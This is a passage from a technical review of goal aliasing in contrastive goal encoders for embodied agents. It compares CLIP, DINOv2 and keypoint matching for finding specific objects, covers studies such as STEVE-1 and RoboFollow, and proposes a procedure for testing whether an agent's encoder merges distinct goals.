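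Chang and colleagues also used recordings from the same homes to compare ways of picking the goal object from the stored pictures. The table shows how often each method chose the right object.

| Method | Same category, with a threshold (%) | Same category, best match (%) | All objects, best match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, keypoints | 92.1 | 95.2 | 72.6 |
| Photograph, CLIP | 79.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
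| Description, CLIP | 69.4 | 72.6 | 51.6 |

CLIP did much better here than in the simulated homes. Picking the best of a few stored objects is easier than deciding at every step whether to stop, and if a home has only one couch, knowing the category is enough to identify it. Still, the result suggests that CLIP embeddings preserve some differences between individual objects.

These figures help separate errors caused by the encoder from errors caused by the threshold. Suppose the goal chair scores 0.62 and another chair 0.58. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot accepts whichever it sees first, and raising the threshold to 0.6 fixes the problem. But if the other chair scores 0.66, no threshold can accept the goal chair and reject the other.

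CLIP's error rate with photographs was 21.0% when it used a threshold and 17.5% when it didn't, so the threshold accounted for only 3.5 points. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the robot never stored the goal object or miscategorized it. These failures can explain at most about 4.8 points, since keypoint matching succeeded for 95.2% of goals. So CLIP seems to have ranked a wrong object above the right one for roughly 13% of goals.

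### Counting arrivals at the wrong object

In *Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments*, Barsellotti, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024) directly measured how often an agent reaches the wrong object of the right category. They placed personal belongings such as backpacks, mugs and teddy bears in scanned homes. Each of their 1,193 test episodes had one target and, on average, 2.9 other objects of the same category and 7.2 of other categories. The agent received either three pictures of the target on a plain background or three written descriptions of it.

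Researchers counted how often the agent stopped within a metre of an object that was in the right category but wasn't the goal. They then removed those objects and ran the test again.

| Agent | Success (%) | Stopped at wrong object of right category (%) | Success without those objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, pictures | 14.8 | 26.2 | 23.1 |
| CLIP, pictures | 9.6 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| CLIP, descriptions | 3.1 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
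| ZSON, pictures | 9.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 |

DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, had the highest rate of wrong arrivals, which suggests that captions are not the only cause of the confusion. Barsellotti and colleagues found that its features correspond strongly between objects of the same category, which makes it hard to choose a threshold that accepts only the target.

CLIP's lower rate does not show that it was better at telling objects apart, because 51% of the matches it signalled were for camera images with no object of the right category, compared with 3% for DINOv2. The two encoders also used images of different resolutions, so the comparison does not cleanly test the effect of captions.

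Removing the similar objects raised DINOv2's success rate by 8.3 points, far less than its 26.2% rate of arriving at the wrong object. Even without them, the agent never signalled a match in 61% of episodes. It had particular trouble with small objects and never reached the right keys, wallet or watch. Most of its remaining failures therefore happened because it did not see or recognise the target.

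ZSON improved by only 1.3 points, although it had stopped at wrong objects in 21.1% of episodes. Barsellotti and colleagues had fine-tuned it to identify the right object, and they suggest that similar objects therefore affect it less, but that does not fit well with so many wrong stops. Some of these stops may be due to chance, because all the objects lay on beds, tables, sofas and similar surfaces, and an agent that simply heads for furniture will often stop near one. With 2.9 similar objects for every target, such an agent would stop near them about 2.9 times as often as near the target, and ZSON did so 2.3 times as often. Counting ZSON's stops near objects of other categories would help to show how many of the wrong stops were due to chance.

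Written details helped CLIP very little. When it was given just the category name instead of the full description, its success rate rose from 3.1% to 3.5% and its rate of wrong arrivals from 9.3% to 10.2%.

They also compared DINOv2's errors with the average similarity of its embeddings within each category. For eyeglasses, the average similarity was 0.85 and the agent stopped at the wrong pair in 33% of episodes. For toys, the figures were 0.14 and 3%. The correlation across all 18 categories is only about 0.45, which is weaker than the "strong" relation they describe. Laptops, for example, had an average similarity of 0.35, but the agent stopped at the wrong one in 49% of episodes.

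Keypoint matching succeeded in only 3.3% of episodes on this benchmark. The benchmark's pictures showed each target on a plain background, whereas the photographs in Krantz and colleagues' experiment showed the object in its surroundings. Keypoints may have worked well in that experiment partly because they helped the robot recognise the place.

### CLIP-blind pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a way to find images that CLIP nearly merges. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. If the vectors have length one, these limits correspond to distances below 0.32 and above 0.89. They called the results CLIP-blind pairs, and sorted the differences that CLIP had missed into nine kinds:

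- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relation to other things
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text in the image
- viewpoint and perspective

Their test has 15 pairs of each kind, with a caption for every image. An encoder gets a pair right only if it matches both images to their captions, so guessing independently for each image would get 25% of pairs right. The original CLIP scored 19.3%, and the best of ten CLIP-style models scored 39.3%. Larger networks and more training data helped only on pairs that differ in colour and appearance or in state and condition. The researchers selected pairs that CLIP handles badly, so these scores do not show how common such pairs are.

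Some of these mergers would be harmless in a goal encoder. A robot that has to reach a particular chair should do the same thing whether the photograph shows the chair from the left or the right. But colour or a specific feature may be the only difference between two chairs. A policy with a sensitivity of 5, as in the earlier example of soft aliasing, could also still vary its output by 1.6 between two embeddings that are 0.32 apart.

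The search also misses any pair of images with similar DINOv2 embeddings. For instance, it would leave out images of two different pairs of eyeglasses if their DINOv2 similarity were 0.85, even if CLIP gave them the same embedding.

### Repairing the encoder

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, tried to make CLIP's image encoder keep more detail. Their aim was to increase the mutual information between an image x and its embedding E(x),

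$$I(x;E(x))=H(x)-H(x\mid E(x))$$

where H(x) measures the variety of the images and H(x | E(x)) is the uncertainty about an image that remains once its embedding is known. The encoder can't change H(x), so it has to reduce H(x | E(x)).

Li and colleagues did this with an image generator that produces pictures from CLIP embeddings. The generator receives a noisy copy of a picture along with the picture's embedding, and predicts the noise. It can predict the noise more accurately when the embedding contains more of the picture's useful detail, so they kept the generator fixed and adjusted the encoder to reduce the prediction error. Because the generator already worked with CLIP embeddings, keeping it fixed encouraged the new embeddings to stay compatible with CLIP's text encoder.

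This raised the original CLIP's score on the 135 blind pairs from 19.3% (26 pairs) to 32.6% (44 pairs). Two other repairs that use image generators, DIVA and GenHancer, reached 25.9% and 31.9%. For orientation, the number of correct pairs fell from two of 15 to none, which could easily be chance.

Keeping more detail was not enough. When Li and colleagues trained the generator along with the encoder, the prediction error fell slightly further, but the score on the blind pairs was only 27.4%. They suggest that the embeddings had moved away from those the text encoder could match.

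*Eyes Wide Shut?* describes another repair, which mixes DINOv2 features into the input of a language model that accepts images. This improved the model's answers about visual details but made it worse at following instructions. A robot that takes both written and photographic goals could face a similar trade-off.

Li and colleagues' main tests covered captions, labelling the parts of images, and language models, but not navigation. The repaired encoder might help a robot find the particular chair shown in a photograph. For an agent like ZSON, though, the extra detail could make it harder to switch from goals given as photographs to goals given as words, because the word "sofa" doesn't specify any of that detail.

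### Newer robots check before they stop

Later navigation systems have done better on the simulated benchmark where Krantz and colleagues reached a 56.1% success rate. UniGoal, which accepts categories, photographs and descriptions as goals, reached 60.2% with the help of keypoint matching. *VLingNav* (2026) reports 60.8% without it, so a single network can now do about as well as a system with a separate matching step.

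*AnyImageNav* (Deng, Yuan and Fang, 2026) reached 82.6%. Its robot uses DINOv2 to decide where to explore and to spot views that resemble the photograph. A separate model of 3D geometry then tries to estimate where the photograph was taken. If the model's confidence is high enough, the robot goes to that position. Otherwise, it keeps exploring. If DINOv2 confuses two chairs, the robot may lose time at the wrong one, but it will stop there only if the geometric check also fails.

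The result is close to the 84.5% that Krantz and colleagues' robot achieved with perfect recognition. Some of the gain may come from better exploration, so the success rate alone does not show how many arrivals at the wrong object the geometric check prevented.

This kind of geometric check needs a photograph, so it can't help with written goals. *OmniNav* (2026) gives an example where UniGoal reached a relevant part of the building but stopped at the wrong object of the right category. OmniNav avoided this error by checking the object's attributes and its relations to nearby objects, though it took less efficient routes than the strongest competitors. *Context-Nav* (2026) shows similar errors in two other systems, and labels each attempt by whether the robot reached the target, stopped at a similar object, stopped at an unrelated object or ran out of time. The examples in both papers were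 selected, so they don't show how common each outcome is.

*ProCompNav* (2026) attributes such errors to the way most systems match each object to a fixed description instead of comparing objects with one another. If the description "wooden chair" fits two chairs, the robot may accept both, even with a perfect encoder. It then needs to find a feature that distinguishes them, and may have to ask the user about it.

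*PInVerify* (2026) tests recognition separately from exploration, using the personal objects from Barsellotti and colleagues' benchmark. It has 3,000 test pairs, split equally among the same object, different objects of the same category, and objects of different categories. The agent can view an object from six directions at two distances before deciding whether it is the target. An agent that accepts many wrong objects of the right category but few from other categories has recognised the kind of object but not the individual one.

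## How to find merged goals before the agent acts on them

Researchers can look for merged goals in the embeddings, or give the agent one goal after another and record where it ends up. Tests on the embeddings take much less work, but the simplest of them can miss an encoder that merges every goal with another.

### Total variance

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, trained simulated robots to explore without a task. Each robot was rewarded for actions whose consequences its contrastive encoders predicted badly. To check for collapse, they plotted the variance of the embeddings during training. The variance stayed steady for most of training, so they concluded that the encoders were not giving every input the same vector.

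The plot can rule out complete collapse, but very little else. These embeddings have 64 dimensions and length one, so their total variance depends only on their mean, z̄:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2=1-\|\bar z\|^2$$

An encoder with only two outputs can have the same variance as one that spreads its unit-length embeddings evenly over the whole sphere. If it gives half the goals the vector u and the other half −u, the mean is zero and the variance is 1, as with an even spread, but all the variation lies along one line. The variance is zero if all the embeddings are the same, because the mean then also has length one.

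Plotting each coordinate separately may not help either. If every coordinate of u is 1/8, each coordinate has a variance of 1/64, the same as if the embeddings covered the sphere evenly.

### Effective rank

Effective rank does detect this kind of collapse. De Melo Costa and colleagues compute it from the singular values σ₁, …, σᵣ of the matrix of embeddings:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sigma_j}$$

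If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is r. For the values 5, 1, 1 and 1, the shares pᵢ are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. Their entropy is 1.07, so the effective rank is about 2.9 out of a possible 4.

These are the singular values of the score matrix for the building with two rooms and four goals. The embeddings that reproduce this matrix have singular values √5, 1, 1 and 1, which give an effective rank of about 3.7. Two studies can therefore report different ranks for the same encoder if they compute them from different matrices.

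Effective rank can miss a merger. In the same building, the two-dimensional encoder that separates all four goals and the one that merges B1 with B2 both have singular values of 5 and 1, so both have an effective rank of 1.57.

With more goals, a single merger has almost no effect on the effective rank. Suppose a thousand embeddings of length one are spread evenly over 64 dimensions, giving an effective rank of exactly 64. Moving one embedding onto another that is orthogonal to it lowers the effective rank to 63.999. Merging all thousand goals in pairs can leave it at 64 if the 500 remaining embeddings are spread just as evenly.

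A low rank does not prove that an encoder has merged anything, since a thousand goals can have distinct embeddings around a circle.

Some evidence links effective rank to performance. De Melo Costa and colleagues studied more than 800 configurations of encoders trained without negatives. A change to the network that made collapse less likely raised both the effective rank and the accuracy of classifiers trained on the embeddings. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents*, found a similar pattern in simulated humanoid robots. When they divided the features inside the agents' networks into groups and made each group sum to one, the agents learned faster and the effective rank of the policy's features rose.

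That change also limited the size of the features and reduced errors in the value estimates, so the higher rank may not explain the faster learning. Neither study tested goal encoders. In Zheng and colleagues' robot arm experiments, 16-dimensional embeddings worked better than 512-dimensional ones, so a higher rank is not always better.

Effective rank may be more useful as a warning during training. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained an image classifier and shuffled the labels every 20 epochs, its effective rank fell and more of its neurons became inactive. A sudden drop in a goal encoder's effective rank would be a good reason to stop and check individual goals.

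### Suspicious pairs

Aliasing is a relation between two goals, so a direct test has to compare pairs of goals. The basic method is to list the pairs with the closest embeddings and check whether they are far apart by another measure.

One such measure is the number of steps between the goals. In a maze, a breadth-first search can find this for every pair of cells. If two cells are 40 steps apart but have nearly the same embedding, the encoder has probably merged them by mistake. The overall correlation between embedding distance and steps is less useful, because one merged pair hardly changes it. The correlation can also be low when no cells are merged, as it was for the random codes in Sakib and colleagues' maze, where it was close to zero.

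A harmful merger can also look harmless when the two goals are only a few steps apart. For example, "lamp on" and "lamp off" may be one press of the switch apart, but an agent that confuses them will fail.

When the goals are photographs, a second encoder can provide the other measure, as in the search for CLIP-blind pairs. This method finds only differences that the second encoder represents.

Comparing the best actions for the two goals is the most relevant check. The action-sufficiency gap measures the same problem as an average over all goals, whereas a list of pairs shows which goals the agent will confuse. However, this check needs a reliable source of best actions, such as an exact search or a policy trained without the encoder.

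A small gap between two embeddings may still be large enough to use. To judge this for photographs, take about 20 pictures of one unchanged goal in different light and see how much their embeddings vary. Let Δ be the distance between the average embeddings of two goals, and s the standard deviation of single pictures along the line between them. If the variation is normal and equal for both goals, a classifier that chooses the nearer average makes an error with probability

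$$P(\text{error})=\Phi\Big(-\frac{\Delta}{2s}\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error rate is 31% when Δ = s, 16% when Δ = 2s and 2.3% when Δ = 4s. For written goals, paraphrases can replace the repeated photographs. Coordinates have no such variation, so for them the policy's sensitivity is a better guide.

Two embeddings can also be far apart in a direction that makes no difference to the agent. Suppose the critic compares actions a and a′ in the same state. Changing the goal from g to g′ changes its preference for a over a′ by

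$$\big(\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,a')\big)\cdot\big(\psi(g)-\psi(g')\big)$$

Suppose a push to the left has φ = (1, 0, 3) and a push to the right has φ = (−1, 0, 3). Two goals with embeddings (0.5, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0, −1) are 2 apart, but the critic scores the left push 1 point higher than the right push for both, because the goals differ only in the third coordinate, where the actions are the same. It therefore helps to calculate this difference in scores for each goal in a suspicious pair, or to give the policy both embeddings in the same state and compare its actions.

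Random samples of goals can miss mergers. Suppose an encoder merges a million goals in pairs. A random sample of a thousand goals contains 499,500 pairs, but on average only 0.5 merged pairs, and about 61% of such samples contain none. A better approach is to change one feature of a goal that matters, such as the colour of the box, and compare the embeddings of the original and changed goals.

### Why high training accuracy proves little

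An encoder's accuracy at picking out true partners has the same weakness as a random sample. In batches of 256, the encoder that merges a million goals in pairs could still be right 99.987% of the time, because the true partner's twin is rarely in the batch. The Sokoban encoder had a similar problem, with near-perfect accuracy but poor distances.

Putting the twin into the batch on purpose gives a much better test. If the only candidates are the true partner and its twin, an encoder that merges them will be right 50% of the time.

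Even this may not show whether the encoder is at fault. If nothing in the recorded data predicts whether the lamp is on, the best possible encoder also scores 50%. More training on the same data would not help, and the researchers would have to collect trajectories in which someone presses the switch.

### A table of commands and outcomes

Behavioural tests can find mergers that matter even if nobody knows which feature the encoder has lost. Researchers give the agent each goal many times and record which goal it reaches, including goals it was not given. The following invented results are for a delivery robot with three destinations and 100 runs per command.

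| Destination given | Reached depot | Reached office | Reached workshop | Reached none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 88 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Office | 85 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Workshop | 3 | 2 | 55 | 40 |
| No destination | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

The average success rate for the three destinations is about 50%, but this average doesn't distinguish between two problems. When sent to the office, the robot reaches the depot almost as reliably as when sent to the depot, so it navigates well but has the wrong goal. When sent to the workshop, it often fails to reach any of the three destinations, which suggests trouble with the route.

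The last row helps identify a robot that ignores its command. If the office row looked like the row for no destination, the robot would probably be following its habits rather than confusing the office with the depot.

### STEVE-1 in Minecraft

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) includes a table of this kind for an agent that plays Minecraft. The agent's goals are embeddings from MineCLIP, a pair of encoders trained contrastively on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. The policy started as a network that had learned to imitate 70,000 hours of play. The researchers then trained it on recorded games, using the MineCLIP embedding of a short clip from up to 200 steps later as the goal. A player can give the agent a video clip or a written instruction, which a small extra network converts into a video embedding.

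They tested 11 short tasks, including chopping wood, collecting seeds and swimming, with ten 2.5-minute runs for each. For every run, they measured the closest the video came to each of the 11 goals in MineCLIP's embedding space. If the agent follows its goals, the runs that come closest to a goal should be those in which the agent had that goal.

With video goals, this was true for all but two tasks, where Lifshitz and colleagues say the agent mixed up digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater.

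They also watched the same videos and judged for themselves what the agent had done. This time they found three exceptions: the agent broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater. Only the confusion between swimming and going underwater appears in both lists.

#### When one encoder sets the goal and judges the result

In the automatic test, MineCLIP both supplied the goals and scored the results. If it merges two goals, every video is equally close to both, so an agent that always does one task when given the other would still get a perfect score on each.

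A full table can reveal such a merger, because the two goals will have identical scores in every run, but it can't show whether the agent did the right task. The scoring may also show confusion that the agent's behaviour doesn't. This could be why digging and getting dirt looked mixed up in the MineCLIP scores but not to the human reviewers, though the reviewers' judgements were subjective and there were only ten runs per goal.

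The game's own records offer an independent check. Lifshitz and colleagues counted how much dirt the agent collected after different written instructions.

| Instruction | Dirt collected on average (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.6) |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 (0.9 to 4.5) |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 (2.8 to 5.0) |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 (5.7 to 12.7) |
| A longer version of "get dirt" | 26.7 (19.9 to 33.5) |

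The agent collected more than twice as much dirt when told to get dirt as when told to dig, so it distinguished the two written goals. The mix-up occurred with video goals, which have different embeddings, so these counts do not show whether the agent confused those.

The two wordings of "get dirt" differed by 17.5 blocks, while "get dirt" and "dig as far as possible" differed by 5.3. Changing the wording had a larger effect than changing the goal. In a table with one wording per goal, an effect of the wording could easily look like a difference between goals, or hide a real one.

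Item counts can't measure behaviors like swimming, which adds nothing to the agent's inventory. A test of swimming needs the agent's position or a human observer.

#### Which way to read the table

For each outcome, Lifshitz and colleagues checked which command produced it best. A harmful merger can pass this test. In the invented table, the robot reached the office in 6 runs when sent there, compared with 4 and 2 when sent elsewhere. But the office command also led it to the depot 85 times. Researchers should therefore also check which outcome each command usually produces. This is easy with counts but difficult with embedding distances, because some goals may look closer than others to almost any video.

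Some outcomes also overlap. Digging often produces dirt, and an agent that goes underwater will usually swim first, so reaching the other goal may be part of reaching the right one. Recording the order of events and where the agent stays at the end can help separate the two.

#### Strengthening the command

STEVE-1 often ignored its goal and continued with the habits it had learned from human players. Lifshitz and colleagues reduced this problem with classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation. At each step, the network calculates its scores for the possible actions once with the goal embedding z, written f(z), and once without any goal, written f(∅). The agent then uses

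$$(1+\lambda)f(z)-\lambda f(\varnothing)$$

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. By adjusting λ, they got the agent to collect 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without guidance.

Guidance can also help diagnose merged goals. For two goals with embeddings z₁ and z₂, the term without a goal cancels, and the scores differ by (1 + λ)(f(z₁) − f(z₂)). At λ = 7, the value used for video goals, this difference is eight times as large as it is without guidance. Identical embeddings give a difference of zero at any λ, so if increasing λ makes the agent behave differently for the two goals, their embeddings are close but not identical.

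#### The nearest animal

One of STEVE-1's most common mistakes was generalizing too far. Given a video of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. Lifshitz and colleagues relate this to goal misgeneralization and think the tendency probably comes from the MineCLIP embeddings. They note that generalizing this way can be useful when there is no cow nearby.

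A test with a cow as the only animal would miss this mistake. The scene should contain a cow and a sheep, with the cow closer in half the runs and the sheep closer in the other half. Otherwise, the agent may reach the right goal just because it is nearest.

#### Changing how the goal reaches the policy

In *STEVE-Audio*, Lenzen, Raut and Melnik (2024) kept STEVE-1's policy but gave it goals as sounds. They trained new networks to convert recordings into the kind of embedding the policy already used. On five of six item-collection tasks, the agent collected more with sounds than with written instructions.

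When its goals were sounds, the agent did much worse on block-placing tasks, because placing dirt sounds very similar to digging it up. The same policy did better on these tasks when its goals were videos or text, which suggests that the problem was in how the agent received its goal, not in its ability to place blocks. The test measured success at placing, so it doesn't show whether the agent dug instead.

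Giving the agent the same goal in another form is an easy way to locate a fault. If the agent then succeeds, it has the necessary skill.

### Telling a wrong target from poor execution

A robot that reaches for the wrong cube needs a different repair from one that drops the right cube. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores these failures separately in nine robot-control models. The models take written instructions and do not use contrastive goal encoders of the kind described here, but the scoring method would work for agents that do.

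The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the object, position or route in the instruction, and the execution score measures whether it completes the corresponding movement. A robot that reaches for the right cube and fails to grasp it can get credit for intent but not for execution.

Most of the scenes contain 16 possible tasks, so the robot has many chances to choose wrongly and can't guess the right task from the camera image alone. Guo and colleagues measure this ambiguity as the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known. It averages 3.78 bits in their training data, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO, another set of robot tasks.

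The table shows some of the results for instructions used in training. In the tests with moved objects, the instruction was the same but some of the objects had swapped places.

| Model and test | Intent (%) | Execution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, spatial relations, familiar layout | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| π0.5, spatial relations, objects moved | 45.5 | 43.8 |
| π0, spatial relations, familiar layout | 98.2 | 98.2 |
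| π0, spatial relations, objects moved | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.6, object properties, objects moved | 23.7 | 5.8 |

π0.5 lost most of its score by choosing the wrong target, since its execution score was nearly as high as its intent score. GR00T N1.6 often chose the wrong target too, but it also failed to complete many of the movements it had started correctly.

π0's intent score of zero is particularly informative. In one of these tests, the robot has to pick up the block to the right of the red ball after the red and green balls have swapped places. A robot that chose blocks at random would sometimes be right. Six of the nine models scored zero with moved objects, which suggests that they systematically chose something else. Guo and colleagues think the models had learned to associate each instruction with a fixed position.

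This is different from goal aliasing because π0 could tell the instructions apart, as shown by its almost perfect execution of 16 different instructions in the familiar layout. It reached the wrong target because it had learned the wrong meaning for each instruction. An intent score alone can't distinguish this error from merged goals, because it doesn't record which wrong target the robot chose.

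Guo and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot. It picked up the blue cube in four of five attempts but never picked up the red one, and in one attempt at the red cube it went for the blue one instead. A merger that favours the blue cube might produce this behaviour, but a single described attempt is weak evidence.

Their other experiments show that an agent may fail to use a distinction even when part of its network can make it. One model used a vision–language network that correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about the objects in the scene. After training as a robot controller, the model had an intent score of only 6.3% when the objects moved. An agent can therefore pass a test on its embeddings and still confuse its goals.

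Guidance, which had worked well for STEVE-1, made π0.5 worse. On familiar tasks involving object properties, its intent score fell from 93.6% to 43.6% at the higher of two guidance settings. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model's prediction without an instruction is a guess among many possible tasks, so comparing against it adds mostly noise.

### Separating aliasing from ambiguity

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) offers a way to measure how much of the confusion in such a table comes from goals that lead to the same behaviour. The paper is about how well an observer can infer a person's goal from what happens rather than about goal encoders, but the mathematics also applies to an artificial agent.

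Let G be the goal and ξ the resulting trajectory. Put two goals in the same behaviour class, B, if they give the agent the same action probabilities in every situation it can reach. The uncertainty about the goal that remains after watching the trajectory is then

$$H(G\mid\xi)=H(G\mid B)+H(B\mid\xi)$$

H(G | B) measures aliasing, which occurs when different goals produce the same behaviour. H(B | ξ) measures ambiguity, which occurs when different behaviours lead to trajectories an observer can't tell apart.

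For example, suppose a robot has four equally common destinations, so the goal carries 2 bits. Its policy is the same for the depot and the office, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty half the time, or 0.5 bits of aliasing on average. It steers differently for the workshop and the pharmacy, but a faulty wheel takes it to either one at random, which adds 0.5 bits of ambiguity. Repairing the wheel would remove only the ambiguity, and separating the depot from the office in the encoder would remove only the aliasing.

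A positive aliasing term does not always indicate a harmful merger, because two goals may share the same best action. In a simulation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues with five goals and eight actions, the agent always chose the best action for its goal, yet aliasing occurred in 33.1% of 50,000 random situations. It averaged 0.138 bits, compared with 1.687 bits of ambiguity.

The term can also be zero when two goals are almost merged. The definition requires exactly equal probabilities, so a difference of 0.001 puts the goals in separate classes. The confusion between them then counts as ambiguity and may look like a mechanical problem. With a real network, researchers would have to treat nearly equal probabilities as equal.

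Summarizing the whole table by its mutual information would also be a mistake. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with two goals in which the outcome provides 0.9 bits about the goal and the person succeeds 90% of the time. Swapping the two outcomes leaves the information at 0.9 bits, but the person then never succeeds. Researchers therefore need to check whether each command leads to its own goal, as well as whether different commands lead to different outcomes.

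When goals overlap, a good success rate does not rule out merged goals. Suppose each run satisfies two of 11 equally common goals on average, and the agent achieves the one it was given 80% of the time. A bound that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove for overlapping goals then guarantees only 1.30 bits of information about the goal, which requires at least three different behaviours, far fewer than 11.

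### A test procedure

These tests work best together, with the cheap ones narrowing down which goals to test in the running agent.

1. List the differences between goals that matter for the task, and make pairs of goals that differ in only one of them.
2. Embed these goals along with several thousand random ones. Include repeated photographs or paraphrases of the same goal.
3. Calculate the total variance and effective rank. If either is very low, investigate the training before going further.
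4. List the pairs whose gap is small compared with the variation on one unchanged goal. Add random pairs that are close in the embedding but far apart in steps or in a second encoder.
5. Give the policy both embeddings in the same states, and keep the pairs for which it acts the same way when it should not.
6. Run the agent with each goal of a suspicious pair, and with no goal. Make both targets available, and vary which one is closer.
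7. Record where the agent goes and stays, using measurements that don't depend on the goal encoder. Score its choice of target separately from its execution.
8. If it reliably reaches the wrong target, give each goal a distinct code and retrain the policy, along with the critic if it also uses the embeddings. If the error disappears, the encoder was probably the cause.

The first five steps take little compute. Comparing 10,000 embeddings involves about 50 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can process quickly. Most of the compute goes to running the agent. If an agent makes no wrong arrivals in ten runs, its true rate of wrong arrivals could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a wrong arrival, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

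Testing 20 suspicious pairs, with 59 runs for each goal in a pair, requires 2,360 runs. At 2.5 minutes per run, as in the STEVE-1 tests, this would take about 98 hours. A simulator can do many runs in parallel, but with a physical robot, someone would need to reset the scene each time.

Sampling goals at random may reveal a difference that nobody thought to list, but only if the sample includes both goals of a merged pair. A second encoder may miss the same distinction as the first. An agent may also pass every test because the scenes never require the missing distinction, as when a room has no switch for the lamp.
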